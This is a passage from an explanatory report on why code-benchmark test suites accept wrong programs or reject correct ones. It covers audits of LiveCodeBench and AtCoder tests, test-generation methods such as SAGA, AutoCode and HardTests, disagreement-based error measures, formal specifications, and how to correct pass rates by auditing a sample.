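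Ma and colleagues also built a stronger suite, called CodeCompass, and compared it with a later version of LiveCodeBench on 101 AtCoder problems that both include. These problems come from contests held after AtCoder stopped publishing its tests, so LiveCodeBench probably used generated tests for them. With 40 tests per problem, LiveCodeBench's suites caught 79% of the wrong programs that people had submitted, and CodeCompass's caught 93%. But LiveCodeBench's suites caught every known wrong program on only 20% of the problems, and CodeCompass's on only 30%.

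On CodeCompass, the models' average pass rate was 9.56% lower in relative terms, so an average of 40% would become about 36%. About one in ten accepted programs therefore failed the stronger suite, which makes the figure roughly comparable with the 20% and 40% from LeetCode. The figure is probably an underestimate, since CodeCompass also misses some faults.

A rough calculation suggests that LiveCodeBench's tests missed a much smaller share of the models' wrong programs than of people's. Seven models averaged 27.5% in C++ on all 270 CodeCompass problems. If their average was similar on the 101 shared problems, their LiveCodeBench average was about 30.4%, and the tests accepted only about 4% of the programs that CodeCompass rejected. The same tests missed 21% of people's wrong programs. One likely reason is that contestants fix obvious errors before submitting, whereas these models often failed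 hard problems with programs that almost any test would catch. A stronger model probably makes fewer crude mistakes, in which case the tests would miss more than 4% of its wrong programs.

The stricter suite also changed the ranking. For example, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B swapped places. The swap shows that a ranking can depend on the tests, but it is weak evidence that LiveCodeBench had put the worse model first. On the full set of 270 problems, the two models' C++ scores were 17.04% and 15.93%, a difference of three problems, which could easily be due to chance.

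### Why other estimates are much lower

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench "in a sample of 101 examples" and credits the figure to Ma and colleagues. The 101 probably refers to the shared AtCoder problems and not to programs, because no whole number of wrong programs out of 101 gives 6.5% (six would be 5.9% and seven would be 6.9%). The 6.5% may be an average over several models. It does not appear in the text of the 2025 paper, which gives only the relative drop of 9.56%, and may come from the later conference version. The 6.5% is hard to compare with the higher LeetCode figures because it is unclear which programs it describes, and because the AtCoder problems include easy ones while the LeetCode figures cover only medium and hard problems.

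*Precise Debugging Benchmark* also reports its own check of 216 faulty programs that models had repaired, 24 from each of nine models. All 216 repairs had passed LiveCodeBench's tests, and LeetCode rejected only four of them (1.85%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.7%). The four rejections came from four different models, which is too few to tell whether the tests favoured any of them.

This rate doesn't apply to programs written from scratch. Each repair started from a correct program into which a model had inserted one or more small faults. The researchers kept only faults that the existing tests detected, so a repair that left one in place would normally fail. A repair that passed but was still wrong would generally have introduced a new fault or fixed the old one only for the tested inputs. The rejected repairs also tended to change more of the program than necessary, which makes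 them more like newly written code.

| Accepted programs that were checked | Stricter check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions to medium LeetCode problems | LeetCode's judge | 20% |
| Solutions to hard LeetCode problems | LeetCode's judge | 40% |
| Solutions to 101 AtCoder problems | CodeCompass | about 10% |
| Repairs of LeetCode solutions with inserted faults | LeetCode's judge | 1.85% |

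None of these figures is a general error rate for LiveCodeBench. To correct a new model's score, researchers would have to re-judge a sample of that model's accepted programs, ideally at each difficulty level.

### Comparing scores from different months

Every problem in LiveCodeBench has a release date, so users can compare a model's scores on older and newer problems. Jain and colleagues used the dates to check for contamination, meaning that a model has seen a benchmark's problems in training. A 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about 60% on problems from May 2023 but about 0% on LeetCode problems from September.

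Stricter tests could also lower scores on newer problems. The declines appeared mainly on LeetCode problems, which had generated tests. Some of the newer ones also had failing tests from LeetCode's judge. Suppose a model writes correct programs for half of the old problems and half of the new ones, but the tests catch 80% of its wrong programs on the old problems and 95% on the new ones. Its score would fall from 60% to 52.5%.

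Stricter tests cannot explain DeepSeek's fall from 60% to almost zero. They should also have affected models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3, which showed no comparable decline over the same months. Contamination is therefore the better explanation. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems released up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Contamination, harder problems or stricter tests could each cause such a drop.

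The source of the tests has changed since then as well. Benchmarks could use official tests for AtCoder problems from 2023 and most of 2024, but they have to generate tests for newer ones. If the generated tests miss more faults than the official ones, scores on the newer problems will be higher even if the models haven't improved. Running the old and new models on the same problems with the same tests removes this difference, but the tests may still miss more of the newer model's mistakes.

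### Faults that official tests miss

Contest sites' official tests are incomplete too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie et al., 2026) looked for wrong programs among 20,375 human-written submissions that AtCoder had accepted. The submissions covered 106 problems from levels D to F of the Beginner Contest, with up to 200 C++ programs per problem.

Five coding agents each wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. They had the problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the programs being audited. The expected output for each input was the majority answer from eight accepted solutions. A separate program, written from the problem statement, checked that each input was legal.

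One agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, exposed 589 wrong programs, or 2.9% of the sample. Of these, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. They came from 74 of the 106 problems, so the result doesn't depend on a few badly tested ones. Some of the failing inputs were tiny. In one task about repeated pieces of text, an accepted program returned 0 for "aa", although the correct answer was 1.

The other four agents found 317 more, for a total of 906, or 4.4% of the sample. Each agent found between 514 and 597, so even the most successful one missed about a third. Xie and colleagues call 906 a lower bound. They discarded 1,094 other suspected programs because the inputs that exposed them were illegal, and they didn't look for legal replacements. They also left out programs whose only fault was being too slow.

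The overlap between the agents' findings gives a rough idea of how many faults remain undetected. Codex found 459 of the 776 wrong programs that the other four agents found, or 59%. If Codex found the same share of all the wrong programs in the sample, there would be about 1,000 wrong programs in total. The real number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one agent to expose are likely to be hard for the others.

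The findings seem reliable. Reference solvers written separately for each problem matched all the expected outputs behind the 589 findings, and a person who checked 203 of the 906 overturned none. But the sample covers only the first accepted submissions for each problem, about 9% of the C++ total, so 2.9% and 4.4% are not error rates for AtCoder as a whole.

Xie and colleagues also measured how many known wrong programs each suite caught, using 26,682 submissions that AtCoder had rejected.

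| Test suite | Known wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| Official tests | 93.6% |
| Tests from the five agents | 91.9–93.2% |
| Random inputs, up to 50 per problem | 82.7% |

The agents' suites trailed the official tests by at most 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.9 for the random inputs. The official tests scored below 100% mainly because some of these programs failed them by running out of time, and the comparison counts only wrong answers and crashes.

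This comparison favours the official tests, because every program in it had already failed them. The search among accepted submissions favours Codex, because every program there had already passed the official tests. The official tests rejected 1,136 programs that Codex's tests missed, and Codex exposed 589 faulty programs that the official tests had accepted. Each suite therefore catches faults the other misses, but the two counts come from different groups of programs, so they don't show which suite is better overall.

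### "Ground truth" and the size of the gap

The audit shows that "ground truth" is too strong a term for official verdicts, though researchers often use it. A rejection is good evidence that a program is wrong or too slow, but an acceptance means only that the program passed that particular set of tests.

This also matters for expected outputs, because benchmarks often use an accepted submission as the reference solution. If a benchmark picked one at random from the audited sample for each of the 106 problems, about five of those references would be wrong on some legal input. A test with such an input could accept programs that share the reference's fault and reject correct ones, so a benchmark with reference outputs can still have some false rejects.

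Requiring several accepted solutions to agree reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. When Xie and colleagues repeated the check with three reference solutions instead of eight, they still caught all 589 wrong programs, whereas a single reference caught 92.5%. But on one problem, the researchers flagged 123 programs as wrong because they disagreed with the eight solutions. The researchers withdrew all 123 findings after a larger pool of 200 accepted submissions agreed with the flagged programs. The official tests had accepted programs on both sides of the disagreement.

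False accepts in the official tests also make the measured gap between self-written and official tests too small. Suppose a model passes 60% of problems on the official tests and 65% on its own inputs with reference outputs. If between 2.9% and 4.4% of the officially accepted programs are wrong, as in the audited sample, true accuracy is about 57% to 58%, and the score on the model's own inputs is about 7 to 8 points too high, not 5. The same correction would matter much less if the measured gap were 40 points. These figures are only an illustration, because the audit covered human-written programs, and the official tests may miss a larger or smaller share of the faults in model-written ones.

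Even a gap of zero would not prove that both scores are right, because each suite can miss faults that the other catches, and these misses can cancel out.

The audit also suggests that better inputs could remove much of the gap that remains when the expected outputs are correct. If 40% of a model's programs failed the official tests, and random inputs missed 10.9% of those failing programs, the pass rate on random inputs would be about 4.4 points higher than the official one. That is close to the largest excess in the 2025 AtCoder experiment, 5 points. With inputs like those from the weakest of the five agents, the excess would be about 0.7 points. This estimate assumes that the tests catch faults in model-written programs as often as in human-written ones. The agents also had an accepted solution to work from, which a model writing tests for a new task wouldn't have.

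## Building more independent tests and correcting the pass rate

The AtCoder audit showed that well-chosen inputs can catch nearly as many wrong programs as official tests. Building a suite of that quality takes several steps, each preventing a different error. Some errors will remain, and checking a random sample of programs shows how much they distort the score.

### From a task to a test suite

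The tests should be written from the task description before any code exists, because models detect fewer faults once they have seen a faulty program. The model should also not see the tests or their results until it has chosen its final program. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 33 studies of how researchers judge software patches and warns that hiding the tests gives only one kind of independence. Hidden tests may still contain the model's misreading of the task if the same model wrote them, and those written by human developers may have appeared in its training data.

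The suite then needs several kinds of input. For the run-length task, it could include these:

| Kind of input | Example | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Every small case | all 1,092 lists of one to six numbers with values from 1 to 3 | `<=` instead of `<` |
| Boundary | a single number | code that assumes there are at least two |
| Adversarial | a list whose longest run is at the very end | code that records a run only when the next one starts |
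| Maximum size | 200,000 increasing numbers | code that restarts its count from every position |

*AutoCode* combines exhaustive small inputs, random and extreme inputs, and inputs designed to exceed the time limit. These kinds of input catch many of the same wrong programs. In a test on recent contest problems, the full set accepted 1.3% of wrong programs. Leaving out the exhaustive inputs raised this to 1.7%, and leaving out the time-limit inputs raised it to 1.4%, an increase within the margin of error.

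Every input must also be legal. The run-length program returns 1 for an empty list, while another correct program might return 0 or crash. If the task requires at least one number in the list, a test with an empty list would reject correct programs. The usual safeguard is a validator, a program that checks each input against the limits in the problem statement.

A model can write the validator, but it may get the limits wrong. *AutoCode* has a model write 40 sample inputs, 10 legal and 30 that narrowly break a rule, and then three candidate validators. It keeps the validator that classifies the most samples correctly. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) runs the validator on the worked examples in the problem statement, which reveals a validator that is too strict. It has no automatic way to detect a limit that the validator fails to check. Human experts make such mistakes too.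 One problem in the 2007 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest, had an incorrect test.

To obtain the expected outputs, test builders run several accepted solutions on each input and compare the results. For their HardTests dataset, He and colleagues use up to eight human solutions per problem and accept the outputs if two of the solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Problems with several right answers, such as finding a valid route through a network, need a checker, a program that decides whether an answer is acceptable instead of comparing it with one stored output. In HardTests, 25.4% of the problems need a checker.

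Finally, the builders run the suite on programs they know to be wrong or correct. In Yu and colleagues' method, a model then writes a new test to reject any wrong program that passes and loosens any test that rejects a correct one. The final error rates should come from a separate set of programs, since the suite will look better on those used to improve it. The script that runs the tests also needs checking. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair benchmark in which the patched PHP interpreter was used in judging its own tests.

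### What the main methods gain

Without legality checks and checkers, generated tests can reject many correct programs. Wang and colleagues applied their validators to 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, the dataset released with AlphaCode, and found that only 67.1% were legal. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the dataset's tests rejected at least 90% of the wrong programs but also at least 90% of the correct ones. AlphaCode's developers had estimated only the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so their estimate didn't count correct programs that were rejected.

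CodeContests+ replaces these tests. One model writes an input generator and another writes a validator. The first model revises the generator using the validator's error messages until every input is legal. Wang and colleagues counted the problems on which the test suite classified both correct and wrong programs with high accuracy. With about 98 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had almost twice as many such problems as the original, which had 101 tests per problem. With 25 tests per problem, it still had over 80% more than the original.

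HardTests relies on more varied inputs. The paper compares its tests with those in TACO, an older dataset in which a model wrote the inputs directly. Of the GPT-4o programs that passed HardTests, 93% were correct, compared with 88% for TACO. HardTests also passed 96% of GPT-4o's correct programs, while TACO passed 75%. Of the human-written programs that passed HardTests, however, 79% were correct, compared with 81% for TACO, so its only advantage there was that it rejected fewer correct programs.

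*AutoCode* compares five sets of tests on the same 195,988 human submissions to 7,538 problems. Half of the submissions are correct. The last column gives the threshold described earlier, *m*/(*m* + *r*), for each set. If a model's accuracy is above that threshold, the tests understate it.

| Tests | Wrong programs accepted (*m*) | Correct programs rejected (*r*) | Score too low above a true accuracy of |
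|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% | 14% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% | 21% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% | 30% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% | 32% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% | 21% |

Many of the false rejects probably come from illegal inputs or from tasks with several right answers. If the rates in the table applied to a model with a true accuracy of 60%, that model would score about 35% on CodeContests and 53% on AutoCode.

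The rates depend heavily on the sample. He and colleagues found in their own experiment that HardTests rejected about 7% of correct human programs, compared with 26% in the other team's experiment. The two teams used different problems and submissions, and they may have handled tasks with several right answers differently.

*AutoCode* also reports 98.7% agreement with official verdicts, compared with 81% for HardTests, but the two figures come from different experiments. The 98.7% is for 720 recent problems on which the developers could not run the other methods. Models wrote the submissions for these problems, and a newer model wrote the tests. On the shared set of 7,538 problems, AutoCode's agreement was 91.1%, still well ahead of the other methods.

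### Learning from human mistakes

SAGA, a method by Ma and colleagues, gives the test-writing model human solutions as well as the task. The model studies ten correct solutions per problem to see which special cases they handle. It also compares a programmer's correct solution with the same person's last failed attempt and looks for inputs on which the two give different answers. For example, if someone fixed a run-length program by changing `<=` to `<`, the comparison would lead the model to test lists with equal neighbours.

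Ma and colleagues tested SAGA on 270 recent problems, with about 41 wrong human submissions per problem and 50 tests for each method.

| Method | Wrong programs caught | Problems on which it caught every known wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to seed inputs, as in HumanEval+ | 71.12% | 15.15% |
| Random inputs | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA with correct solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
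| SAGA with failed attempts only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| Full SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

Full SAGA missed about half as many wrong programs as random inputs did, but at least one known wrong program still passed on two-thirds of the problems. If the failed attempts used to guide the tests were also used to evaluate them, the gain would be partly circular. Such overlap can't explain most of the gain, because the version that used only correct solutions did nearly as well.

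The detailed instructions mattered too. With a simpler prompt, the tests caught 84.54% of the wrong programs. Ma and colleagues also trained a model with only 7 billion parameters on SAGA's output, and its tests caught 89.44%, so the method doesn't need a large model once the training data exists. These measures don't show how many correct programs SAGA's tests reject.

### When stronger tests reject correct programs

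Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They wanted to train models to write faster code and first had to strengthen the tests in CodeContests. For each problem, a model wrote ten input generators, each of which produced 15 inputs. They kept a generator's 15 inputs only if at least two human solutions gave identical outputs on all of them.

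On a sample of 257 problems, the new tests lowered the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. The average share of supposedly correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%. At these rates, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 63% on the old tests and 55% on the new ones, so the stricter tests would give the less accurate score.

The average hides large differences between problems. On 121 of the 257, the new tests rejected no additional correct programs, but on 20 they rejected more than half. Chambon and colleagues give three possible reasons for such a rejection:

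- The input may be illegal or too large for the time limit.
- The task may have several right answers.
- The "correct" program may contain a fault that the original tests missed.

In the last case the new test is right, so the 10-point drop overstates the number of new false rejects.

The researchers therefore filtered the tests. They removed correctness tests on which more than 20% of the correct programs ran out of time, or more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer, with a limit on how many tests they could remove per problem. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still failed more than 25% of its correct programs or passed more than 5% of its wrong ones. Chambon and colleagues warn that strict filtering can leave mostly easy problems, because those with tricky edge conditions cause the most disagreement. A strictly filtered benchmark may therefore be less useful for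 measuring performance on hard tasks.

### Tests without a reference solution

If a new task has no accepted solution, a model can write a simple, slow program to check the fast one. For the run-length task, the slow program could examine every stretch of the list separately and keep the longest increasing one. Running both on all 1,092 small lists would reveal most slips in either.

*AutoCode* uses this check when a model invents new contest problems. It discards a problem if the fast and slow programs disagree, which raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. The remaining 6% may include misreadings, because if a model wrongly uses `<=` in both programs, they will still agree on every list.

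Another option is to pool tests from several models. Pooling the inputs is safe as long as they are legal. In the AtCoder audit, five agents together exposed far more wrong programs than any one of them. Pooling complete test suites is riskier, because a program must then pass every model's expected outputs. If each of three suites independently rejects 30% of correct programs, the combined suite rejects 66%. It is better to pool only the inputs, ask every model for the expected output, and keep the cases on which they agree. This won't catch misreadings that the models share.

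### What disagreement between programs reveals

When a task has one right answer for each input, two programs that give different answers can't both be correct. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a measure that needs no reference solution. Let *E* be the chance that a program sampled from the model gives a wrong answer on a generated input, and *I* the chance that two sampled programs give different answers on the same input. At least one of the two must be wrong whenever they differ, and the chance of that is at most *E* + *E*. Therefore

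$$I \le 2E, \quad\text{or}\quad E \ge I/2$$

Suppose a model wrongly uses `<=` instead of `<` in 60% of its run-length programs. On [2,2], two sampled programs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so the error rate must be at least half of that, or 24%. The actual rate is 60%. If the model used `<=` every time, the error rate would be 100% but the programs would never disagree, so agreement doesn't prove that the code is correct.

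Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 inputs. On average, disagreement among the programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. When the programs agreed on every input, the average error rate was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. Some of these errors may come from unclear task descriptions or mistakes in the benchmarks' own solutions.

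The researchers also ranked the models by the share of tasks with any disagreement. These rankings correlated closely with those based on reference solutions (0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval), and the researchers conclude that disagreement can replace reference solutions for ranking models. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that repeats the same misreading every time would rank above one that makes fewer but more varied mistakes.

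Disagreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Disagreement revealed 71% of faulty MBPP tasks when GPT-4o's temperature was 0.6, but 54% when it was lowered to 0.2. A developer could therefore make a model look better on this measure just by making its output less varied.

It is safer to use disagreements between sampled programs to decide what a person should check. If the programs return 2 and 4 for [1,2,2,3], a reviewer can work out the correct output from the problem statement in seconds, which gives a reliable test case. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that when a patch behaves differently from the developer's fix, the difference is a reason to look more closely but not proof of a mistake.

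### Formal specifications

A formal specification states in logical terms what a program must do, and a verifier can check a proof that the program does it for every legal input. For the run-length task, the specification must require that the returned number *k* is the length of a strictly increasing stretch in the list and that no such stretch is longer.

The proof shows only that the program meets these conditions, which may be incomplete or wrong. Without the second condition, a program that always returns 1 would satisfy the specification. If the specification's author misread the task and allowed equal neighbours, the verifier would accept a proof of the faulty program with `<=` and reject any proof of the correct one. A model that writes both the code and the specification can therefore repeat a misunderstanding in both, just as it can with tests.

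*VeriContest* shows that experts can overlook missing conditions in a specification. Its 1,006 problems have specifications and proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. After experts reviewed the specifications, the developers paired legal inputs with deliberately wrong outputs, typically more than 2,000 per problem, and checked whether the specifications rejected them. They could automate this check for 85% of the problems, and it exposed 60 incomplete specifications, about 7% of those checked.

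One of these was for a task that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [-1, -1] if the number is absent. The specification did not require each position to be either -1 or non-negative, so it accepted the wrong output [-9, -8]. The accompanying code was correct and the proof was valid, so only the wrong output revealed the gap.

GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, wrote correct code for 97.51% of the problems but correct specifications for only 57.16%. Given the correct code and specification, it found a proof for 13.82% at the first attempt. The low proof rate matters less for scoring because Verus rejects bad proofs and the model can try again. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 found proofs for 48.5% after up to ten rounds of repair using Verus's error messages. A wrong specification is more dangerous because it can lead Verus to accept a wrong program.

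The most practical way to use specifications in a benchmark may be to have people check one per problem and then run it as a checker on every model's output. This accepts every right answer and doesn't require proving the model's code correct, but it can only reveal faults that the test inputs trigger.

### Auditing a sample of results

Even a carefully built suite has unknown error rates for a new model's programs. An audit can estimate them:

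1. Run the suite on all the model's programs and separate the passes from the failures.
2. Draw a random sample from each group.
3. Have experts or an independent judge, such as a contest site's hidden tests, decide whether each sampled program is correct. Experts should not know which model wrote it or whether it passed.
4. Combine the results according to the size of each group, and report an interval.
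5. Repeat the audit for every model.

Let *P* be the pass rate, *c*₁ the share of audited passes that are correct, and *c*₀ the share of audited failures that are correct. The estimated true accuracy is

$$\hat a = P c_1 + (1-P)c_0$$

With *n*₁ audited passes and *n*₀ audited failures, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{P^2\,\frac{c_1(1-c_1)}{n_1}+(1-P)^2\,\frac{c_0(1-c_0)}{n_0}}$$

This estimate works even if the suite barely separates correct programs from wrong ones because, unlike the correction formula, it doesn't divide by 1 − *r* − *m*.

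Take the two models from the earlier example, in which the weaker one scored higher. Each attempts 1,000 problems, and reviewers check 150 of its passes and 100 of its failures.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 77% | 87.5% |
| Audited passes that are correct | 111 of 150 | 81 of 150 |
| Audited failures that are correct | 13 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Estimated true accuracy | 60% | 50% |
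| 95% interval | 54% to 66% | 43% to 57% |
| Estimated false-reject rate *r* | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated false-accept rate *m* | 50% | 80% |

For the stronger model, the estimate is 0.77 × 0.74 + 0.23 × 0.13, or 60%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. The audit reverses the ranking, putting the stronger model ahead by about 10 points. The interval for this difference, 1 to 19 points, excludes zero, although the intervals in the table overlap slightly. With much smaller samples, the audit could still show that both scores were too high, but probably not which model was better.

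More of the checks should go to the larger and more uncertain group. For the stronger model, auditing 200 passes and 50 failures would reduce the margin from 5.6 to 5.1 points. But the audit still has to include failures, because many direct tests reject most correct programs.

The standard error formula fails when an audit finds no mistakes. If all 150 audited passes are correct, the formula gives this group a standard error of zero, although up to about 2% of the passes could still be wrong at 95% confidence. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

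Independent checks can also be wrong. Some faulty programs pass official contest tests, and human reviewers may reject a good solution because it looks unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches were worded differently from the developers' own, so reviewers should judge what a program does rather than how closely it resembles the reference.

Wu and colleagues also recommend keeping uncertain judgements as a separate category. Suppose the reviewers were unsure about nine of the stronger model's 111 correct passes. The model's estimated accuracy would be 60% if all nine were correct and 55% if all were wrong. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on uncertain judgements, which a larger sample would not resolve.
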